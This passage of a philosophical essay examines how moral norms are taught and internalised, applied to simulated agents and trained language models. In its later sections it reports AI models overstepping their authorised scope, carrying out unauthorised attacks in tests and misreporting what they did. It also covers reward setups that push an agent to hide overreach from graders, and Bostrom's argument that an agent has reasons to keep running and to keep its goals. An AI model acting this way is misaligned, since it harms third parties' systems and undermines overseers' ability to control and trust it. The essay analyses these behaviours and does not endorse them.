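The rule prevents one useful lie, fails to prevent a harmful one, and makes her feel guilty about a lie that does good. A guilt of 6 would stop all four lies. Stopping the last one would lose a net benefit of 5, but stopping the third would avoid a net harm of 4, and stopping both would spare her 8 units of guilt. The stricter rule would therefore be better by 7, minus any extra cost of teaching it.

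A single general principle, such as the Golden Rule, would avoid crude categories, but Kaplow and Shavell think young children would find it hard to learn and people would misjudge the consequences in their own favour. Rabin used an example of two religions to make a similar case for simple rules.

Whether guilt or virtue works better depends on how many people will comply. People feel guilty when they break a rule and virtuous when they keep it. Kaplow and Shavell assume that people can feel only so much of either before the feeling loses its force, so it makes sense to use whichever feeling fewer people will have. Suppose 95 out of 100 people will wait their turn in a queue. If each person who pushed in felt 5 units of guilt, the total would be 25, but if each person who waited felt 5 units of virtue, the total would be 475. Guilt is therefore the better choice. If only 5 in 100 would risk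 their lives to rescue a stranger, the totals are reversed and virtue is better.

This conclusion depends on virtue being scarce. Feeling virtuous is pleasant, so if people could feel virtuous with little effort and without limit, society might encourage it simply to make them happier.

The same reasoning applies to giving away most of one's income. If adults taught children to feel guilty about keeping it, most children would probably grow up to keep it anyway and feel guilty. They might then respond less to guilt about lying or violence. Praising the few who give a great deal would work better. Kaplow and Shavell think this explains why people consider such sacrifices admirable but not obligatory. In the model, as a sacrifice gradually grows and fewer people are willing to make it, the best amount of guilt can suddenly drop to zero, which turns a duty into an optional good deed.

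Actual moral feelings seem to follow this pattern, since few people feel proud of waiting in a queue. But Kaplow and Shavell call much of their interpretation speculative. They also point out that parents do not experience all the effects of what they teach, and may fail to instil guilt about acts that harm only people outside the family.

The model also leaves out a difference that matters for internalisation. Kaplow and Shavell consider it largely a question of words whether someone who avoids guilt acts from self-interest or duty. But someone who only wants to avoid guilt may, like Rabin's person under a moral constraint, prefer not to know whom she harms. Guilt might therefore produce the same behaviour as concern for others when the facts are obvious, but not when people can avoid learning them.

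### Why nine people in ten?

Hooker took the overwhelming majority to mean 90 per cent, following the philosopher Richard Brandt. He wanted a figure high enough that the rules would still be rules for the whole society, but low enough that they would have to deal with people who reject them. For example, a code designed for a world where everyone was good would not need to cover crime.

The philosopher Michael Ridge objected that the 90 per cent acceptance level is arbitrary, and that rules chosen for that level may work badly at others. Trying to convert people who don't accept good rules may be arrogant when nine in ten already accept them, but a duty when only six in ten do. Hooker and Fletcher reply that the best code already contains a rule about doing good for others. This rule requires people to try to convert their neighbours if that would do enough good, nothing else they could do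 would help more, and the sacrifice would not be too great.

Ridge proposed choosing the code with the best average result across every level of acceptance. Hooker and Fletcher replied with an invented example in which code A scores 100 whether everyone, half the population or 1 per cent accepts it. Code B scores 323 if everyone accepts it, but −10 if only half or 1 per cent do. Code B has the higher average, 101 to 100, although it does much worse at two of the three levels.

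This is a fair objection to using an average, but Hooker's method can go wrong in a similar way. A code that did slightly better than its rivals when 90 per cent of people internalised it would win even if it did terribly at 60 per cent. Hooker and Fletcher say that the choice of 90 per cent matters little if the resulting rules are plausible. That defence relies heavily on people's existing moral convictions.

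Hooker and Fletcher think Ridge's method would also lead to rules that demand more of each person as fewer others accept good rules. Where almost nobody accepted them, a person might have to make enormous sacrifices. Hooker's rule about helping sets the same limit on required sacrifice however few people help, although someone may have to do more than an equal share. To discourage free riding, his code does not require kindness towards people who refuse to return it.

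The level of acceptance probably also affects the cost of teaching. Raising it from 90 to 99 per cent would mean teaching some of the people who resist most, which could make a less demanding code the best one.

### Should reluctance reduce our duties?

In the example of the three codes, the harder it is to teach people to be generous, the less they owe the poor. This seems to reward them for being selfish. A man who throws rubbish out of his car still ought to stop, even if he says he is too lazy to. The philosopher David Estlund argues that people can be required to do something even if their selfishness makes it very unlikely that they will.

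Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) when at least nine million refugees from East Bengal needed help. He argued that people ought to prevent such suffering if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable moral importance. On his view, rich people owe just as much even if it would be hard to teach their generation to give more.

Hooker can reply that he counts the cost of teaching a whole population, so one lazy man cannot excuse himself. Most people can learn not to throw rubbish out of a car. But this reply doesn't answer the objection if nearly everyone is selfish in the same way. Hooker's main defence is that a moral theory should explain our most confident moral convictions, and most people think extreme sacrifices are admirable but go beyond duty.

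In *Too Much Morality*, Finlay (2007) distrusts those convictions. People want to think well of themselves without giving up much, so they have a motive to believe that morality requires little of them. DeScioli's Typists and Checkers changed their views of fairness when much less was at stake. Finlay also points out that people who make great sacrifices often think they are only doing what they ought to. He argues that just as a driver ought to take the best road to Chicago, one morally ought to sell one's house to help the victims of a tsunami if that is the morally best choice.

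Samuel Scheffler defended the more moderate view in *Human Morality* (1992) that morality has to leave people room to live a good life of their own. Finlay replies that this overestimates how far social convention decides what morality requires. A demanding morality isn't false just because it may discourage people. He separates what someone morally ought to do from what others may reasonably blame her for not doing. A woman who gives hundreds of dollars to tsunami victims may deserve no blame, even though she ought to have given far more.

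Hooker would resist this separation because he thinks that wrongness and blame normally go together, so he and Finlay disagree partly about what "wrong" means. Even if Finlay is right, Hooker's method could identify which norms a society should teach and blame people for violating.

Some of Singer's admirers make that distinction in practice. More than 11,000 people have taken the 10% Pledge run by Giving What We Can, an organisation that his essay inspired. The organisation warns in its introduction to the essay that people who take Singer's argument too literally may feel guilty and do nothing. Kaplow and Shavell had the same worry about guilt. Someone can believe that people ought to give half their income and still ask them for a tenth, because more of them will agree.

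Finlay thinks self-interest is also too demanding. By self-interest he means what would make a person's whole life go best for her, not what she wants now. He imagines a fan of the Chicago Cubs, a baseball team known for losing. The fan would probably have a more rewarding life if he switched to the New York Yankees, but he cares about the Cubs. Similarly, many people care more about their favourite foods than about their future health. A prudential norm may therefore compete with things people care about more, as a norm of helping strangers does.

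Finlay doubts that most people would be better off if they removed the conflict by learning to enjoy helping others so much that it no longer felt like a loss. They would first have to weaken their attachments to their families, hobbies and possessions, and that training could be painful. Hooker counts this burden on the learner as part of the cost of teaching a norm.

### Are demanding norms harder to teach?

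Hooker's limit on sacrifice depends on demanding norms being hard to teach. So does a version of rule-consequentialism by the philosopher Tim Mulgan, who asks which moral outlook would be best to teach the next generation. Sauchelli (2025), in *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*, questions whether such norms are as hard to teach as Hooker and Mulgan suppose. Buddhist novices learn that no lasting self exists, which may make them more impartial. Other people have learned to carry out suicide attacks, human sacrifices and witch-hunts. Sauchelli thinks it is unclear whether teaching them took much effort, apart from starting early.

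Some of these examples are poor evidence about self-sacrifice, because witch-hunts and human sacrifices mainly killed people other than the believers. Novices and suicide attackers are small minorities, and Hooker needs to know what it would take to teach nine people in ten. Some of them, and the fighters at Kudilah, may also have been unusually willing from the start. A novice who accepts that the self is an illusion may still keep the best food for himself. But the examples do show that a strange or demanding belief isn't always hard to pass on.

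Smith's sticker experiment suggests that a norm that demands sacrifice can be easy to teach as a rule but hard to turn into reliable behaviour. Other things can also make a norm difficult, as Kochanska's toddlers showed when they had to tidy up.

The cost of teaching a norm may also depend on how people teach it. If they rely on guilt, as in Kaplow and Shavell's model, a larger sacrifice requires more guilt. But Hoffman thought a parent could get a child to care about the boy she pushed. If so, that concern might lead her to make several sacrifices for him, without the parent necessarily having to instil guilt for each one. Kaplow and Shavell admit that their assumptions about teaching costs are "not grounded in firm knowledge".

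Even if demanding norms cost more to teach, Hooker's conclusion depends on how much more. In the example, teaching people to give half their income cost 90 and teaching them to give a tenth cost 30. If the first figure were 65, the demanding code would still cost more than twice as much to teach, but it would be the best code, with a net value of 35 compared with 30 for giving a tenth. Researchers could estimate such costs by randomly assigning schools to teach different levels of giving, recording the time and distress involved, and checking years later how much the pupils gave when nobody was watching.

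## Artificial agents: norms in simulations and in trained language models

Hooker and his critics argued about how much time and effort it takes to teach a norm, but they didn't measure it. In simulations, researchers can count the steps an artificial agent takes to learn a norm, then change one condition and run the whole population again. These simulations show how readily agents learn norms, comply with them and keep following them when conditions change. Tests of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly measure compliance.

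### Internalisers in a market for web services

Villatoro, Andrighetto and colleagues (2015), in *Self-Policing Through Norm Internalization*, simulated 50 agents that exchange computing services over a network. An agent that shares a service is busy for several steps and can't look for the services it needs, so a purely self-interested agent asks but never shares. If they all did that, none would get anything, which makes sharing a norm of mutual advantage. Two versions of the norm competed, "always share when asked" and "share only if the quality will be high". Service quality falls as a provider takes on more clients.

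The researchers compared two kinds of agent. Calculators learn from experience which action pays best. Internalisers also start by calculating, and comply only if they think a penalty is likely enough. But each internaliser keeps a score between 0 and 1, called salience, for how prominent a norm seems to be among its neighbours. Different events count towards the score with different weights:

| Event | Weight |
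|---|---|
| The agent itself complies | +0.99 |
| The agent itself breaks the norm | −0.99 |
| Someone states the norm explicitly | +0.99 |
| A penalty with a message that a norm was broken | +0.99 |
| A penalty without a message | +0.33 |
| A neighbour complies | +0.33 |
| A neighbour breaks the norm unpunished | −0.66 |

An agent internalises a norm when the norm's salience reaches 1 and the agent's own cost-benefit calculation has produced the same result ten times in a row. From then on, it follows the norm without repeating the calculation. It drops the norm only if the norm's salience falls to 0 and a rival norm for the same situation scores higher.

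Villatoro and colleagues' model gives a penalty with a message three times the weight of a penalty alone. They based the weights on psychological research and cite *Punish and Voice* as a check on them. That paper compared penalties, messages and the two combined in a laboratory game. The difference between the unexplained fine in Haifa and the carefully justified one in Asnières is also consistent with giving explained penalties more weight.

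Self-interest affects internalisation through the ten calculations. Each time an agent decides to break a norm, the norm's salience falls, so if the agent keeps breaking it, the score is unlikely to reach 1. In practice, an agent will usually internalise a norm only after complying has been in its interest ten times in a row, counting penalties. Suppose a penalty takes away 4 units. If sharing means giving up 1 unit, an agent that compares payoffs will share when it expects a penalty more than a quarter of the time. If sharing means giving up 3, it must expect one more than three-quarters of the time. A more demanding norm therefore needs heavier enforcement before agents internalise it. After that, it is as secure as a less demanding one, because agents no longer consider what they give up by complying.

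The researchers built this pattern into the agents rather than discovering it, and they say laboratory experiments should test it. The pattern resembles Mill's account of how a means becomes an end, but it fits less well with the finding that children drew less after drawing for a promised certificate.

Each simulation ran for 20,000 steps. When providers could serve any number of clients and clients accepted any quality, agents internalised "always share". They did so more slowly when each provider could serve only three clients well. When clients also insisted on high quality, some agents internalised the stricter norm, but usually not a majority. In the hardest test, the providers' capacity dropped at step 2,000 and the clients' standards changed at steps 5,000 and 15,000. Agents switched norms after each change. The researchers also varied the number of internalisers in this test from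 0 to 50, and the share of successful exchanges rose in proportion to that number.

At least a few agents had to know the norms from the start. Five out of 50 were enough, but when none did, no agent ever recognised that a norm existed. Internalisers could break a norm in an emergency, but their neighbours counted this as an unpunished violation, so if emergencies were frequent, agents eventually went back to calculating.

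The comparison somewhat disadvantages the calculators, because they never punish violators, while internalisers do so regardless of what they lose by it. A market without internalisers therefore has no punishment, so we can't tell from the results how much of the extra cooperation came from internalised norms and how much from fear of penalties.

### Poisonous and harmless berries

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained agents with reinforcement learning, which makes an action more likely if reward follows it. The agents foraged for berries, and one kind was poisonous. The poison took effect only later, so the agents had trouble learning which berry had harmed them. They learned to avoid the poisonous kind better when other agents punished them for eating it.

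Avoiding poison is a prudential norm, but the agents still found it hard to learn because the benefit came too late for them to connect it with what they had eaten. Punishment gave eating poison an immediate bad consequence. Kaplow and Shavell had suggested that people need moral teaching about imprudence for a similar reason.

The researchers then added a second taboo, against a harmless berry. Agents who obeyed this "silly rule" gave up food for no direct benefit to anyone, yet the population did better overall. Köster and colleagues think the rule gave agents more practice at enforcement, which made them better at enforcing the useful rule. This result differs from Simon's model, in which pointless lessons are a drawback of the docility that lets people learn useful ones.

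Agents can also learn norms by watching others. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) describes a learner that observed three experienced agents with different roles, such as farmer and cleaner, and worked out which rules would explain their behaviour. Within 300 steps it was confident of most of their norms, whereas agents that learn norms without this kind of reasoning need millions of steps. The learner had less evidence for the cleaner's duty to clean a dirty river. It also made some false inferences: when the other agents happened to avoid something, it sometimes inferred a rule against it that nobody followed.

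The paper calls this internalisation, but it measures how strongly the learner believes that a rule exists. Smith's 3-year-olds also believed in equal sharing. A learner that infers rules from others' behaviour should learn a rule that demands sacrifice about as easily as one that benefits the follower, provided it can see others follow both.

### What could benefit a language model?

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it further, adjusting its internal numbers to make the responses they rate highly more likely. Many models now also work as agents, which run programs, search the web and use other tools to complete a task.

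Calling a norm "prudential" for a trained language model could mean that following it is good for the model itself, helps with the task, or is rewarded in training. For an agent repairing a faulty program, testing the program before reporting success helps with the task. Asking permission before using an outside service slows the work and may halt it if the user says no, and stopping when told to ends it.

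Developers can reward all of these in training, but that reward doesn't count as a benefit here, for the same reason that sanctions don't count for people. Whether a norm is good for the model depends on whether the model has interests, but success at the task is easier to measure. Judged by task success, testing the program is prudential, while asking permission and stopping when told are sacrifices.

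In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) explains why an agent with almost any long task has a reason to keep running, even if it places no value on its own survival. The agent can do more towards a future goal if it is still running next week.

### Finishing the job and staying within scope

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately report what it had or had not done.

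Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, on the difficulty of keeping a model within its authorised scope while "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes hard. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor but worse at staying within scope. This would be expected if following the norm of staying within scope makes an agent less likely to succeed, but one model is not enough to establish that one change caused the other.

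A simple calculation shows why developers can't make the penalty for overreaching as large as they like. Suppose that finishing a task earns 1 point in training, and that an extra tool raises the chance of finishing from 50 to 90 per cent, so using it is worth 0.4 points on average. Suppose also that the graders catch 30 per cent of forbidden tool uses but wrongly penalise 10 per cent of allowed ones.

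| Penalty | Average loss from a forbidden tool | Average loss from an allowed tool | What scores best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | Using both |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | Using only allowed tools |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | Using neither |

The agent learns to overreach if the penalty is below about 1.3 and to be lazy if it is above 4. More accurate graders would widen the range of penalties that avoids both problems. This kind of training can also reward an agent for hiding an overreach from the graders.

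Honest reporting is a case where the different meanings of "prudential" can conflict. An agent that admits a job is half done can still finish it, so honesty barely interferes with the task. But if graders give higher marks to work that looks complete, an honest report can lower the agent's score in training.

The UK government's AI Security Institute had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, reaching a target by tampering with software the target relied on. The rate was 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests.

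In some runs, GPT-6 Astra continued even though its instructions said that anything not listed was out of scope. Sometimes it wrote that an action was out of scope, then gave an excuse for going ahead, such as that the action was harmless or not explicitly forbidden. In those runs the model correctly judged that the norm ruled out the action and took it anyway, much as Smith's youngest children recommended equal sharing but kept their stickers. However, the model's written reasons may not have caused the action, just as the children may have come up with their explanations after choosing.

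These figures count completed attacks, so a low figure may reflect a lack of skill rather than restraint. AISI also ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently because it could tell that the exercise was simulated. But recognising a simulation can't explain every case. Mint reports that earlier in the summer, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, while they were supposed to be completing a cybersecurity test.

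### Rules with reasons

Developers increasingly write down the norms they want a model to follow and train the model on the text. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, includes reasons for its norms. OpenAI trains models on written principles so they can recall the relevant one and apply it while working out an answer.

Giving reasons resembles what Hoffman called induction, and it could help in situations that no rule mentions. An agent that has learned only a list of prohibitions can excuse an action on the grounds that nobody had forbidden it. That excuse is much weaker if the agent has learned a principle that includes why scope matters, for example because the owners of other systems have not agreed to take part.

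A model that follows the reason behind a rule can excuse breaking the rule as harmless, because it has to judge whether the reason applies, and it may judge wrongly or in favour of finishing the task. A flat instruction to ask first does not allow that judgement. Rabin made the same point about believers who had to decide which paupers deserved a dollar. Models may therefore apply explained norms better in new situations, but follow bare rules more reliably when breaking them would help with the task. Developers could check this by training one copy of a model on bare rules and another on the same rules with reasons, then testing both on tasks that were not in the training of either.

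### Aims that training sets directly

Parents reward and punish what a child does and hope that her aims will follow, whereas training directly changes the numerical parameters that produce a model's behaviour. A child also starts with wants of her own, such as a love of stickers, that can conflict with a norm of sharing. A language model has no wants before training, so a norm that demands sacrifice conflicts only with tendencies that training also produced, such as persistence, or that the model learned from human writing. Developers can weaken these tendencies in a way that parents cannot weaken a child's hunger. A norm that requires a model to abandon its task may therefore be hard to instil mainly because the same developers also reward the model for finishing tasks.

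The usual test of internalisation, whether behaviour persists once rewards stop, doesn't work well for language models. A model usually receives no reward after training, and its parameters stay fixed while people use it, so everything it learned persists, including its faults. Changing the situation is more informative. Köster's agents, for instance, might have learned to avoid the forbidden berry altogether, or only when another agent was close enough to punish them. Placing a trained agent alone among the berries would show which it had learned.

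It is also unclear whether a model can make a sacrifice. Some philosophers think only a being with feelings has interests. If they are right and language models feel nothing, then a model loses nothing by stopping when told to, and no norm can benefit it or demand a sacrifice from it. Others think having goals may be enough. On that view, stopping could be a loss to an agent that cares only about its task, but not to one trained to care more about stopping when asked than about the task.

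### Can any goal go with any level of intelligence?

Bostrom argues for the orthogonality thesis, which says that a system with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. On this view, a highly intelligent machine's only final goal could be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

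Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act supports Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, since a machine could then learn every fact about morality without wanting to be moral. But Bostrom thinks the thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some moral truths would motivate anyone who fully understood them, because a machine might plan very well without ever understanding those truths. He allows minor exceptions, such as a system too simple to hold a complicated goal.

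If Bostrom is right, making a machine more intelligent will not by itself make it selfish or self-sacrificing. But his thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and he notes that giving a machine a particular goal may be very difficult in practice. He expects simple goals to be easier to build than human-like values. A norm of helping others at a sacrifice to oneself might then be hard to instil because "helping" is hard to define, regardless of how much sacrifice the norm demands.

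Bostrom also thinks that an agent with a final goal has a reason to keep it, because a later self with different aims would not pursue the present one. But he describes cases where the agent would benefit from changing its goals. An agent whose goals others can inspect may get better deals by making it a final goal to honour its commitments. This is Gauthier's argument without the difficulty of recognising knaves. If nobody can fake a commitment, q is 0, and constrained agents benefit from their constraint however few of them there are, as long as they sometimes meet and recognise each other.

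The philosopher Steve Petersen replied to a later version of Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). He points out that even "make as many paperclips as possible" is too vague to program, because it is unclear whether staples count, or paperclips too small to hold any paper. Nobody could settle all such questions in advance, so a machine with a complex goal must partly learn what its goal is.

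This raises a puzzle, because learning requires a standard of success, and that standard would seem to be the machine's real goal. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence. The machine looks for the version of its goal that best fits all its other beliefs and aims.

He then argues that coherence leads towards ethics. A machine relies on its future selves to carry out its plans. Since software can be copied and altered, no sharp line divides a future self from a separate successor with the same purpose. The machine is also a successor of its designers, so it should interpret its goal in the light of theirs and make paperclips that somebody can use. Its designers' purposes overlap with other people's. A machine that tried to reconcile all these goals would, Petersen thinks, be reasoning ethically.

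The weakest step in Petersen's argument is from understanding the designers' purposes to sharing them. A machine could work out why people want paperclips and treat this as just another fact about people, as Kelly's scholar knows the norms of Sparta without living by them. Petersen cites Gibbard's objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula could aim to maximise suffering. As Petersen expected, language models learn complex aims instead of receiving them ready-made. But GPT-6 Astra sometimes took actions that its own reasoning had placed outside the permitted scope. Petersen was writing about machines far more intelligent than people, and he puts the chance that even those would automatically be ethical at only about 30 per cent. He also makes an exception for machines whose goals are simple enough to specify completely, such as making as many copies as possible of one exactly described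 paperclip.
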